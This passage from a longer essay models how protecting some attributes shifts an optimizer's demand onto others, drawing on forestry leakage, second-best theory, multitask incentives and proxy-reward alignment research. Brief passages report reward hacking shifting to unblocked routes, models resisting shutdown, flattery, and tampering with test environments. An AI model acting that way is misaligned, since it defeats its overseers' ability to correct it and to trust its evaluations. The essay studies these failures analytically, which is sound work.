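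Murray and colleagues conclude from their formula that small reserves leak proportionally *more* than large ones, contrary to the common view that a small project hardly affects the market and can be treated as having no leakage. The same holds for attributes. With the values in the table but a thousand open attributes, protecting one would displace 99.8 percent of what the optimizer had been taking from it onto the others. Each of those would lose only about 0.1 percent more, so someone watching any one of them would probably not notice.

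They also compared the formula with an estimate for the Pacific Northwest, where the timber harvest from public land fell by about 85 percent over ten years after federal restrictions. An earlier model of the lumber market by Wear and Murray had estimated that private owners in the western United States replaced 43 percent of the lost federal timber. Including the US South raised the figure to 58 percent, and including Canada raised it to 84 percent, compared with the formula's prediction of 87 percent. This is a weaker test than it appears, since the elasticities in the formula came from the same lumber model. But the estimate does show that measured displacement depends heavily on the region surveyed, since a survey of only the western states would have found about half of it.

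Displacement shares vary widely in practice. Murray and colleagues estimate that carbon leakage from different US forest programs ranges from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. In one simulation it was slightly negative, which they suggest could happen if protecting a forest raised timber prices enough for owners elsewhere to invest in growing more trees.

Displacement may be low because the open attributes can't supply what the protected one did. Soil, for example, is a poor replacement for water. Murray and colleagues represent this with a number from 0 (no substitution) to 1 (perfect substitution). In the example with ten open attributes, setting it to one half reduces the first rule's displacement share from 82 to 41 percent. They also warn that a source can be easy to replace even when the material is not. Mahogany has few close substitutes, but a logger barred from one mahogany forest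 in Bolivia can still go to another.

### How harm grows with loss

In the table with costs, total loss fell with every rule while total squared loss rose until only two attributes were open. More generally, suppose a loss of *x* does harm *x*^*p*, where *p* is 1 if harm is proportional to loss and larger if it accelerates. Total harm is then *k* times (*v*/(*γ* + *βk*))^*p*. Each new rule takes one attribute out of this sum and makes the remaining terms larger. For *p* above 1, the two effects balance at

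*k* = *γ*/(*β*(*p* − 1))

Total harm peaks at a certain number of open attributes, so protecting attributes increases harm until only that many remain open, and reduces it after that. With *γ* = 2, *β* = 1 and squared losses (*p* = 2), the peak is at two open attributes. If *p* is 3, the peak is at one, so protecting any attribute except the last increases harm. If *p* is 1.2 or less, the peak is at ten or more, so with ten attributes initially open, protecting each one reduces harm.

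Even past the peak, harm may still be higher than it was with no rules. For squared losses, a partial set of rules leaves people better off than none only if the number of unprotected attributes is below (*γ*/*β*)²/*n*. In the table this threshold is 0.4, so people are better off only if all ten attributes are protected.

The farm described at the start was in a better position. Its displacement share of one half corresponds to *v* = 21, *β* = 1 and *γ* = 3. Protecting the water raised total squared loss from 36 to 36.75, but a second rule would bring it down to 35.3, a third to 27.6 and a fourth to zero. Designers who stopped after the first rule because it increased the loss would have missed these reductions.

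In *Allocating Pollution* (2012), the legal scholar Arden Rowell compares giving three people one unit of a pollutant each with giving all three units to one person, under different assumptions about how harm changes with exposure. If harm is proportional to exposure, the total is 3 units of harm either way. If each additional unit a person receives does twice the harm of the one before, spreading the pollutant causes 3 units of harm and concentrating it causes 7. But some pollutants do most of their damage at low doses, and in Rowell's example of one, spreading causes 12 units of harm and concentrating causes only 7.

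Protecting more attributes concentrates a fixed total loss on fewer of them. This reduces the total harm when the first units lost from each attribute do the most harm. For example, if harm is the square root of the loss, a total loss of 10 does 10 units of harm when spread evenly across ten attributes and 3.2 when it all falls on one. Conservationists face a similar choice when a region has to produce a set amount of food. They can farm a small area intensively and leave the rest wild, or farm a larger area less intensively. In *Conserving the Birds of Uganda's Banana-Coffee Arc*, the better choice depends on the species, since some birds have their largest populations under the lowest yields, some under the highest, and some in between.

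### Harm that starts at a threshold

Sometimes a loss does no harm until it reaches a certain size. Suppose the requirement is again 10 units, split evenly, and an attribute is harmed only when it loses more than 3. With ten unprotected attributes, each loses 1 and none is harmed. If the designers protect six, the other four lose 2.5 each, which is still harmless. If they protect a seventh, the remaining three lose 3.33 each, and all three are harmed at once.

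There was no sign of this under the first six rules, which also did no good because there was no harm to prevent. In general, harm begins when *k* falls below the requirement divided by the threshold. The effect of the eighth and ninth rules depends on how harm changes as losses go further past the threshold. If harm is the amount by which each loss exceeds 3, total harm rises from 1 unit with three attributes open to 4 with two and 7 with one. If crossing the threshold does a fixed amount of harm, such as wiping out a species, the total falls from three such harms to two and then one.

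Costs delay the point at which an attribute crosses the threshold. With *v* = 10, *β* = 1 and *γ* = 2, two open attributes lose 2.5 each, which isn't enough to cross it. An attribute crosses only when the ninth rule leaves just one open.

Physicists and engineers use a similar model to study how materials break. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) describes a version in which many parallel fibres between two rigid plates share a fixed load equally, and each fibre has its own breaking point. When the weakest fibres snap, the survivors each carry more, which can snap the next weakest, and so on. A protected attribute is like a snapped fibre in that it no longer carries a share of the load. The resemblance is closer if an attribute that crosses its threshold also stops supplying anything, as a collapsed fishery does.

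Suppose an optimizer needs 10 units a year and takes them in equal shares from four open attributes, which collapse if they lose more than 3, 3, 4 and 6 units a year. Each loses 2.5 units, and all four survive. If the designers protect any one of them, the other three have to supply 3.33 each. At least one attribute with a limit of 3 collapses, its share moves to the others, and they collapse in turn. They collapse only because the shares are equal, since any three of the attributes could supply 10 units without exceeding their limits.

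### Whether the optimizer takes evenly

In the model with costs, the split is even because *γ* is above zero. Each further unit from the same attribute costs more, so the optimizer does best by spreading its demand. Wang and Huang get a similar result for an agent dividing its effort among dimensions of quality. If returns to effort diminish equally on every dimension, the agent puts the same effort into dimensions with the same weight in its objective. They note that the ranking can change when returns differ between dimensions.

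When *γ* is zero, every split is equally good for the optimizer, so the fixed-requirement results depend on assuming an even one. If each further unit is easier to take from the same attribute, as when most of the expense is in drilling the first well, the optimizer does best by taking everything from one attribute. With enough headroom, that attribute loses all 10 units even when ten are open. Protecting it moves the whole loss to another attribute, and neither the largest loss nor the total harm changes until the last rule is added.

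Part of the fixed-requirement result holds however the optimizer divides its demand. For a given total, an even split produces the smallest possible sum of squared losses, so *R*²/*k* is the least harm the optimizer can do when harm is the square of the loss. That minimum rises as *k* falls. With a threshold of 3, three open attributes can lose at most 9 units in total without harm, so a requirement of 10 must push at least one of them over the threshold, though perhaps not all three. An even split does guarantee that the first six rules cause no harm, whereas an optimizer that took everything from one attribute would have done harm before the designers wrote any rules.

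Displaced demand often goes to whatever is nearest. *Reserves in Context* cites research by Oliveira and colleagues in which deforestation on unrestricted land next to forest reserves increased by 300 to 470 percent, much of it attributable to uncontrolled clear-cutting around the new reserves. Location can also matter in models of breaking fibres. *Failure Processes in Elastic Fiber Bundles* (2008) explains that a fibre's position matters when only the neighbours of a broken fibre take on its load, but not when all the surviving fibres share it.

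Suppose the ten attributes stand in a row, each losing 1 unit, and the designers protect a block in the middle. Under the rule in *The Local load sharing fiber bundle model in higher dimensions* (2015), the intact fibres around a broken cluster share its load equally. If protected attributes act like broken fibres, the two attributes next to the block would each lose 1 unit plus half the number protected. With five protected, they would lose 3.5 each and cross the threshold of 3, two rules sooner than with an even split, while the attributes further out would still lose 1. The paper also finds that the gap between local and equal sharing shrinks as the number of dimensions rises from one to five. If this is because each fibre has more neighbours, an even split should be a better approximation for attributes with many close substitutes.

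Fisheries researchers usually can't predict where boats will go after a closure, so some test several possibilities. *Fisheries management in the face of uncertainty* calculates the effect of closing parts of an estuary to gill nets under four patterns of redistribution, including one in which no fishing moves elsewhere. *Could fish aggregation at ocean aquaculture augment wild populations and local fisheries?* assumes fish farms push fishing into the remaining water. It divides the original fishing pressure by the share of patches still open, which is a form of the *R*/*k* rule, and also weights it by the biomass of fish available there. Before that weighting, closing 40 percent of the patches raises the pressure on the others by two thirds.

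*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on a reward that it could exploit in three kinds of ways. When they blocked two of them, the exploitation concentrated on whichever remained. These were ways to get a higher score, not attributes people value, so the experiment supports the idea of displacement but does not show how large a loss it would cause.

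### How long the open attributes last

The farm manager that could move only four units a week emptied two open attributes in half the time it took to empty four. In general, if an optimizer takes *r* units a week, split evenly among *k* open attributes that each have headroom *h*, the attributes last *kh*/*r* weeks. At one unit a week and a headroom of 4, ten open attributes last 40 weeks and one lasts 4.

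If the optimizer instead empties one attribute before starting on the next, the first attribute lasts four weeks whether one or ten are unprotected.

Costs weaken the effect of *k* on time as well. Suppose the optimizer weighs the same values and costs each week, regardless of what it has already taken. Each open attribute then loses *v*/(*γ* + *βk*) a week and is exhausted after *h*(*γ* + *βk*)/*v* weeks. With *v* = 10, *β* = 1, *γ* = 2 and a headroom of *h* = 40, each of ten open attributes lasts 48 weeks, while a single open attribute lasts 12. Going from ten to one cuts the time to a quarter, compared with a tenth under a fixed rate.

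When attributes recover over time, protecting one can cause others to run out that would otherwise have lasted. Suppose the optimizer takes one unit a week in total, split evenly among the open attributes, and each attribute regains up to 0.2 units a week. With five open attributes, each recovers as fast as it loses, so the optimizer can continue indefinitely. If the designers protect one of the five, the other four each lose 0.25 units a week and regain only 0.2, so 4 units of headroom run out in 80 weeks. If they protect two, the headroom runs out in 30 weeks.

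Recovery can also come from the protected attribute itself. Buxton and colleagues expect the fish population outside a new reserve to fall at first, as boats crowd in, and to rise later, as fish bred inside the reserve swim out. The effect on the total catch depends on how heavily people fished before the closure. In an example with a tenth of the water closed, the reserve increases the catch only if fishing effort was more than 50 percent above the level that gives the largest sustainable yield.

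## Unequal attributes and the order of protection

So far we have assumed that losing a unit of soil hurts people as much as losing a unit of rest, and that the farm manager finds both equally easy to take. Real attributes differ in both respects. An optimizer takes first from whatever is easiest to take, which may not be what people would miss least.

### The cheap source

Suppose the manager needs 10 units and can take them from the soil or from the workers' rest. It loses 1 point for each unit it takes from the soil and 1.1 for each unit it takes from rest, because it has to arrange overtime. People lose 1 unit of well-being for each unit of soil and 5 for each unit of rest.

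With no rules, the manager takes all 10 units from the soil, and the harm is 10. The designers see the soil wearing out and the workers sleeping normally, so they protect the soil. The manager then takes the 10 units from the workers' rest instead, and the harm rises to 50. A rule protecting only rest would have changed nothing, since the manager wasn't taking any units from rest. With both rules, the harm is zero.

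A penalty can backfire in the same way. Any penalty on soil above 0.1 points a unit lets the manager score higher by drawing on rest instead. If the designers set the penalty at 1 point a unit, equal to the harm to the soil, the manager takes all 10 units from rest. If they also penalize rest at 5 points a unit, the manager goes back to the soil.

Protecting an attribute prevents the harm from its losses but adds the harm from whatever the optimizer takes instead. Here each unit of soil saved prevents 1 unit of harm, and each unit of rest taken instead causes 5, so the rule on soil helps only if the displacement share is below 20 percent. The leakage estimates for American forest programs fell on both sides of that figure, so the share in a real case could be above or below it.

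With more attributes, the order in which designers protect them matters. Suppose the manager can also take from wildlife, at 1.2 points a unit, and people lose 2 for each unit taken. The table compares designers who always protect whatever the manager is currently damaging with designers who start with the attribute whose loss would hurt people most.

| Rules in place | Harm when designers protect what is being damaged | Harm when designers protect what would hurt most |
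|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 (soil protected) | 10 (rest protected) |
| 2 | 20 (soil and rest) | 10 (rest and wildlife) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the need is fixed and harm is proportional to loss, protecting attributes in order, starting with the one whose loss does the most harm, never makes things worse, because any damage the manager switches to hurts people no more than the damage it gave up. But the policy is awkward to defend, because the designers have to write two rules for attributes that nobody is damaging, and neither rule produces an improvement they could point to.

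### When protecting one attribute spares another

Displacement can also be negative, meaning that protecting one attribute leads the optimizer to take *less* from another. Suppose the manager takes *x*₁ units from one attribute and *x*₂ from a second, and its payoff is

*v*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*γ*/2)(*x*₁² + *x*₂²) + *σx*₁*x*₂

The first term is what the units are worth to the optimizer, and the second is the rising penalty for taking more from either attribute. The last term is new. Economists call the attributes *substitutes* when *σ* is negative, so that taking from one makes the other less useful, and *complements* when *σ* is positive, so that each makes the other more useful.

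With both attributes open, the manager does best by taking *v*/(*γ* − *σ*) from each, provided *σ* is smaller than *γ*. If the designers protect one of them, the interaction disappears and the manager takes *v*/*γ* from the other. With *v* = 10 and *γ* = 4, protecting one attribute raises the loss on the other from 2 to 2.5 if they are substitutes with *σ* = −1, and lowers it from 3.33 to 2.5 if they are complements with *σ* = +1. The displacement share is −*σ*/*γ*, which is 25 percent for the substitutes and minus 25 percent for the complements. The substitutes case is the earlier formula for identical attributes in different symbols, but that formula couldn't represent complements.

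Parking gives an example of each. If a town bans parking on one street near the station, commuters park on the next street, and residents there lose some quiet. If it bans parking on the only lane beside a lake, fewer people come to walk, and the lakeside footpath also wears away more slowly.

When attributes are complements, protecting one can prevent far more harm than the loss of that attribute alone would cause. Suppose again that people lose 1 for each unit of soil and 5 for each unit of rest. If soil and rest are complements, perhaps because ploughing more land means longer days on the tractor, protecting the soil cuts total harm from 20 to 12.5. More than half of that reduction comes from rest, which no rule protects. If they are substitutes, the same rule raises total harm slightly, from 12 to 12.5.

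### The theory of second best

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that an economy with several distortions does not always improve when a government removes one of them. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, reconstructs the proof and argues that it concerns optimization in general, with economics as one application.

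The problem is to choose *n* quantities that maximize a function *F* subject to the constraint *G* = 0. At the maximum, every pair of quantities meets the condition that the rate at which one could replace the other without changing *F* equals the rate at which the constraint allows the swap. Lipsey and Lancaster added a further constraint that keeps one pair from meeting this condition, then solved the problem again. The condition for each other pair gained an extra factor, which depends on how its quantities interact with the pair that failed. This factor generally isn't 1, so the best choice still available violates conditions that it could have met. According to Wiens, later work showed that the original conditions still hold only if *F* and *G* are separable in certain ways, which economists treat as a special case.

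Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, quotes Lancaster's own illustration. One industry is competitive, another is a monopoly that nobody can change, and a regulator sets the price in a third. With the monopoly in place, the regulator should generally set that price above marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), although the textbook rule is to set the two equal. If the regulated product competes with the monopoly's, for instance, a low price draws customers away from the monopoly's product, which people already buy too little of.

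The model with two attributes works the same way. In this example, the designers use penalties, and people value the manager's payoff point for point, so their outcome is the payoff minus the harm. Soil and rest are again substitutes. With no penalties, people get 8. If the designers charge the manager for the full harm to both attributes, people get 11.1. If they charge for the full harm to soil but nothing for rest, people get 7.8, which is worse than with no penalties.

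When rest has no penalty, the best charge for a unit of soil is

*h*₁ + (*σ*/*γ*)*h*₂

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the harms from losing a unit of soil and a unit of rest. Each extra unit the manager takes from the soil changes what it takes from rest by *σ*/*γ* units, and the charge has to cover both effects. For substitutes it comes to 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so the designers should pay the manager a little to use the soil. For complements it is 2.25, more than twice the harm that losing soil does. If *σ* is zero, the payoff is separable, and charging for the soil's own harm is right whatever happens to rest.

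The cheap-source example leads to a similar conclusion but isn't quite an instance of the theorem, which deals with smooth problems and the ratios between quantities. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, warns against reading the result as proof that approximating an ideal is a mistake. He finds it plausible that the best achievable state is also the closest to the ideal if each feature of the world is good in itself, adds its own amount to the total and is always better in larger quantities. This fits the farm, where total harm is a simple sum and a state with less harm is closer to the ideal. But the designers choose only the rules, and the manager then chooses the state. With one of two rules in place, the designers are halfway to the ideal set of rules, while the farm is further from the ideal than when they started.

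Designers often won't know whether two attributes are substitutes or complements. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who lack this information should follow the ordinary rule in each market. If the best setting is equally likely to lie on either side of the ordinary one, and losses grow faster the farther a setting is from the best one, then a move in the wrong direction loses more than a move in the right direction gains. The two-attribute model gives the same result. If *σ* is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the best charge for soil is either −0.25 or 2.25, and the charge that does best on average is 1, the soil's own harm.

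Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, replied that Ng's argument assumes everything else is already as it should be. Real policymakers start from some existing setting, and if they don't know whether the best setting is above or below it, by the same reasoning they should leave it alone. He also doubts that losses keep accelerating. A high enough tax on peanuts ends the sale of peanuts, but it doesn't reduce a community's welfare to zero, so the welfare curve must flatten out somewhere. On the flatter part, a small change in an unknown direction raises expected welfare.

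The disagreement depends on what the designers don't know. Ng's argument favours penalising soil loss if they know how much that loss hurts but have no idea how soil interacts with rest. It gives them no reason to change the present penalty if they don't know whether it is too high or too low.

### Rewarding what people care about most

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can do better if they know each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much good a unit of budget does when spent on that attribute. The sensitivities were fixed at 1 and 5 in the cheap-source example, but in general they change as attributes rise and fall.

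In their recommender, utility is the sum of the attributes and the budget limits the sum of their squares, so an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). The attribute at the lowest level is therefore the most sensitive. Suppose revenue starts at 8, engagement quality and diversity at 4 each, and well-being at 2. These levels use the whole budget and give a utility of 18. From there, a small amount of budget adds four times as much utility in well-being as in revenue. The best possible state has all four attributes at 5, for a utility of 20.

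Theorem 3 applies when designers can reward only *J* attributes. They choose the *J* with the highest sensitivities, all strictly higher than the rest. Their score is people's own utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at their present levels. In some region around the starting state, any move that raises this score also raises utility, because the optimizer moves budget from attributes where it does less good to attributes where it does more. Sensitivities shift as it does so, but the effect of that shift grows with the square of the distance from the starting state, so nearby it is too small to cancel the gain.

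The theorem assumes an *efficient* optimizer, which disturbs no more than it must. It never moves to a state if another feasible state scores at least as well, keeps every attribute at least as close to its starting level, and keeps at least one closer. Without this assumption, an optimizer could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. The farm manager, for example, could burn down a hedge to save a minute's driving. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 3, the best gain the designers can guarantee with such an optimizer is zero, which they get by switching it off immediately.

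Theorem 3 is also about rewards. A rule that protects the workers' rest keeps it from falling, but the manager still moves budget from other things into yield. If that budget did people more good where it was, every transfer leaves them worse off, however well the rule protects rest.

### Changing the objective along the way

The guarantee in Theorem 3 is local, so in Proposition 4 the designers check on the optimizer at regular intervals, rank the sensitivities again and change the rewarded set to match. Utility keeps rising until the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. The optimizer must also move slowly enough that it can't leave the safe region between checks.

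Suppose the recommender's designers can reward one attribute at a time, and they begin with well-being. How far utility can rise under the guarantee depends on which attribute the system takes budget from. If it takes only from revenue, well-being catches up with engagement quality and diversity at 4, and utility is then 19.2. If it takes only from diversity, well-being and diversity meet at 3.16, and the guarantee runs out with utility at 18.3. The speed limit also matters in the second case, because people are worse off than at the start once well-being has passed 4 and diversity has dropped below 2. With three rewarded attributes, the guarantee lasts until all four are equal, which is the best state.

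Proposition 2 concerns the stricter remedy of holding every omitted attribute constant. With the same kind of score as in Theorem 3, the score then equals utility in every state the optimizer can reach, so the optimizer can't raise one without raising the other. This holds for any set of rewarded attributes, but it doesn't guarantee that utility can rise. If the recommender's designers reward well-being alone, nothing can change, because the budget is fully used and the system isn't allowed to take from any other attribute. Rewarding engagement quality and diversity doesn't raise utility either, because those two are already in balance. Rewarding revenue and well-being brings both to 5.83 and utility to 19.7.

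This amounts to protecting every omitted attribute at once, and leaving even one unprotected removes the guarantee. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard to keep an optimizer from changing a set of attributes that is presumably large and unknown.

Proposition 5 combines the two remedies. At each step the designers reward the most sensitive attribute together with the least sensitive one, and the optimizer holds the others constant. Repeating this leads to the best feasible state. In the recommender it takes three steps:

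| Pair rewarded | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| Well-being and engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The budget has to come from somewhere, and rewarding the attribute where budget does the least good makes the optimizer take it from where people will miss it least. Because that attribute also counts towards the score, the optimizer stops taking from it once a further transfer would do more harm than good. On the farm, the manager had instead chosen its source by what was easiest for itself.

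### Neth's objection and the rule of stopping

Neth replies that the problem arose because designers lack the information this strategy needs. Any attribute may be in the rewarded pair at some point, so designers must be able to measure all of them. To rank the sensitivities, they must also know how utility responds to each attribute in each state, which means measuring utility itself. And they must make the optimizer hold constant some things they may not be able to observe. Neth asks why designers who could do all this would use a proxy. He adds that the proof relies on compactness, which he had already criticized.

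Designers can choose the pair without exact measurements, because they only need to know which attribute is the most sensitive and which is the least. A video site might learn from a yearly survey that community well-being is in short supply long before anyone can turn well-being into a number for a recommender to optimize. But Proposition 5 next requires putting well-being into the score, and a yearly survey isn't enough for that. Holding the other attributes fixed doesn't help either. So Neth's objection still applies to Proposition 5, and most of it applies to Theorem 3, which also needs a score built from the attributes people care about most.

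Neth does accept the broader idea of changing a proxy over time. He proposes a less demanding version, "chill optimization", in which the designers stop the optimizer once utility starts to fall. After each stop, they try to build a better proxy and start again. They need to know whether utility is going up or down, but they don't need to measure it.

This rule doesn't guarantee that people reach the best state, or even that they gain anything, since utility might fall from the start. In the recommender, though, it can allow utility to keep rising after the guarantee in Proposition 4 ends. If the system rewards well-being and takes only from revenue, utility keeps rising after well-being passes 4, and the designers would stop the system when utility peaks at 19.7. If it takes only from diversity, they would stop it at a utility of 18.3, just where the guarantee ends.

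All of this depends on noticing the fall in time. Neth points out that the effects of optimizing a proxy may be delayed. Suppose the farm manager needs its 10 units every week, the designers have protected only the soil, and exhaustion takes eight weeks to show. By then the harm has reached 400, compared with 80 if they had protected nothing. Utility can also fall for reasons unrelated to the optimizer, such as a natural disaster, and designers may struggle to tell which cause is responsible. The rule also assumes that an AI system will let people switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks this problem is easier to solve than finding the best proxy for every state.

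Stopping also doesn't help the designers choose what to protect next. The obvious response to a fall in utility is to protect whatever has just been damaged. On the farm with three omitted attributes, protecting them in that order raised harm from 10 to 50, then lowered it to 20 and finally to zero. Stopping promptly each time would shorten the period at 50 but wouldn't prevent it.

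## Rewarding some attributes and drawing effort from the rest

The designers have to reward the farm manager for wildlife to get it to plant a new hedge, and this reward adds a demand on land and labour. Economists worked out much of the theory of this case by studying how employers should pay people whose jobs involve several tasks.

### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort among tasks, and more effort on one task can make effort on another more burdensome. When it does, a stronger reward for the first task draws effort away from the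 second.

Suppose one more unit of effort is worth *b*₁ to the school if it goes into basic skills and *b*₂ if it goes into higher-level thinking, and the school can measure only basic skills. Each extra unit that a teacher puts into basic skills takes *c* units away from higher-level thinking. If the measurement is exact, the best reward for a unit of effort on basic skills is

*b*₁ − *cb*₂

With *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = 2, the best reward is 0.5 when *c* is 0.25 and zero when *c* is 0.5. When *c* is above 0.5, the best reward is negative, so the school should charge teachers for test preparation even though it does some good. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, *c* is negative and the best reward is more than 1. When scores are noisy and teachers dislike risk, the best reward is closer to zero than the formula gives.

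This is the formula for the best charge on soil when rest carried no penalty, but with rewards instead of charges. Holmstrom and Milgrom call their results variations on the theme of second best.

Holmström (2018), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, concludes that an employer can encourage a hard-to-measure task either by paying for it directly, however poor the measure, or by paying less for whatever competes with it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the second idea to AI, where a designer may do better by rewarding the measurable task less strongly than they could.

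Reducing the reward helps only if something else also motivates the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without extra pay. The farm manager has no motive besides its reward. If its designers halve the points for each tonne of maize, the plan with the highest yield still scores highest, so the change does nothing to protect the soil.

### Rewarding both tasks or neither

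In the extreme case, how hard the work is for the worker depends only on the total time worked, not on how that time is divided among tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours.

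If a contractor gets any bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends no time on detail. On a fixed wage, contractors gain nothing by favouring either and are willing to divide their time as the owner asks. The fixed wage is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This could explain why bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, but rare in home remodelling. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another explanation, that homeowners often change the design midway, which would void a bonus clause.

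In a second version of the model, a worker produces output and looks after equipment whose value nobody can measure. If the employer owns the equipment, a commission on output would lead the worker to neglect it, so a fixed wage is best. If the worker owns the equipment, the worker already benefits from looking after it, and a high commission on output keeps the worker from being too careful with it. Rewarding both activities or neither can work, but rewarding only output fails.

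Fast-food chains fit this pattern. According to the research that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. The two kinds of restaurant were otherwise very similar.

### Forbidding the alternatives

Employers also use rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker who can spend time on the employer's task, which pays a commission, or on personal activities such as private phone calls. The employer can forbid a personal activity but can't limit it to a set number of minutes. The worker spends time on each permitted activity until another minute of it is worth no more than the commission he could earn in that minute.

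Suppose an hour of work is worth 20 to the employer, and *t* hours of some hobby are worth 16√*t* to the worker. With a commission of 8 an hour, the worker spends an hour on the hobby and gains 16, while the employer loses 20, so the two together do better if the employer forbids the hobby. With a commission of 12, the worker spends only 27 minutes on it and gains 10.7, while the employer loses 8.9, so the employer should allow it. Strict rules therefore make more sense when rewards are weak. The employer may do better to forbid a more valuable activity than a less valuable one, because a worker can spend far too long on something very enjoyable.

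When a ban rules out a hobby in this model, the worker puts all the freed time into work. The commission sets the value of an hour, so the worker still spends the same amount of time on each remaining hobby. This corresponds to *β* = 0 in the earlier model of rising costs, where protecting one attribute displaced nothing onto the others. If each further hour of work paid less than the last, some of the freed time would go to the other hobbies.

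Anderson and Schmittlein's research on electronics manufacturers, which Holmström and Milgrom discuss, found that firms tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure. Holmström adds that these employees earned fixed wages and couldn't sell other firms' products, while independent representatives worked entirely on commission and were free to sell them. The pattern fits the prediction about rules, but it also fits the earlier argument about asset ownership, if the asset is customers' goodwill.

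### Giving the tasks to different agents

A school could also have one teacher teach basic skills and another teach higher-level thinking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where many small tasks are divided between two identical workers, the best arrangement gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the hardest to measure, with weak rewards. Neither worker can then neglect a hard-to-measure task for an easy-to-measure one. Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that some tasks can't be separated, because a worker producing goods can always work faster by taking less care.

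AI developers can run many copies of one model and give each a different objective. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) proves that combining the copies' outputs can produce results that no single reward would elicit from one copy. This can happen when each copy's output has only a few of the desired qualities and the combination has more. The paper also shows that some ways of combining outputs add nothing.

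If the farm had a second program rewarded for wildlife, the first program would not have to divide its effort between wildlife and yield. But the two programs would still compete for the same land and water.

### A fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems. An agent's work has *N* dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, and an evaluation covers *K* of them. The agent has a budget *B* of effort, such as computation. Effort on a dimension improves it, with diminishing returns. The designers value dimension *i* at *wᵢ* per unit of quality, and the evaluation rewards it at *rᵢ*.

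The *alignment gap* *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour instead of the designers' own aims, which the agent has partly absorbed. Wang and Huang propose to estimate it by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation. The agent then divides its effort as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities, with these *effective weights*:

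- *λrᵢ* + (1 − *λ*)*wᵢ* for an evaluated dimension
- (1 − *λ*)*wᵢ* for an unevaluated one

The agent puts effort into a dimension that earns no reward only because of the second term, which corresponds to the teachers' willingness to teach unpaid subjects.

Proposition 1 shows that if every dimension gets some effort in both the agent's division and the one the designers would choose, the agent puts too little into every unevaluated dimension, and the total value of its work is lower than it could be. In the proof, the ratio of effective weight to true weight is 1 − *λ* for every unevaluated dimension and higher for every evaluated one. If the agent put more effort into an unevaluated dimension than the designers would choose, it would have to do the same for all the others, which would exceed its budget.

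Wang and Huang call the ratio the *distortion index* and suggest computing it before deployment to find the dimensions most at risk. In their example, people rating a model's answers can't easily tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, so the reward overweights user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the index predicts flattery.

A dimension with an index above 1 can get less than its ideal effort, although they also state that it gets more. Suppose *λ* = ½, and the designers value three dimensions equally, at 1 each. The evaluation rewards the first at 2 and the second at 10 and ignores the third. The first then has an index of 1.5. If quality is the square root of effort, the first gets only 7 percent of the effort instead of the ideal third, because nearly all the effort goes to the second. Designers therefore need to compare the indices with one another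 rather than with 1.

Wang and Huang offer their model as a single explanation for flattery, padded answers and other kinds of gaming. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, instead treats neglect of unmeasured qualities as one of several distinct mechanisms. Others include exploiting visible test cases and tampering with the test environment. The survey warns against combining the mechanisms into a single rate. How often a model cheats on tests is therefore poor evidence of how much it neglects qualities the tests don't measure.

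### Adding rewards one at a time

Proposition 1 does not establish whether evaluating more dimensions makes the neglected ones worse. An invented example within Wang and Huang's assumptions can show this. Suppose there are ten dimensions, ten units of effort and *λ* = ½, and the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The designers value every dimension at 1, and each evaluated one also earns a reward of 1. The effective weights are then 1 for evaluated dimensions and ½ for the others.

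With square-root quality, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so an evaluated dimension gets four times as much as an unevaluated one. Each unevaluated dimension gets

2.5/(2.5 + 0.75*K*)

| Dimensions evaluated (*K*) | Effort on each evaluated dimension | Effort on each unevaluated dimension | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none evaluated | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 9.65 |
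| 3 | 2.11 | 0.53 | 9.43 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 9.49 |
| 9 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 9.88 |
| 10 | 1.00 | none unevaluated | 10.00 |

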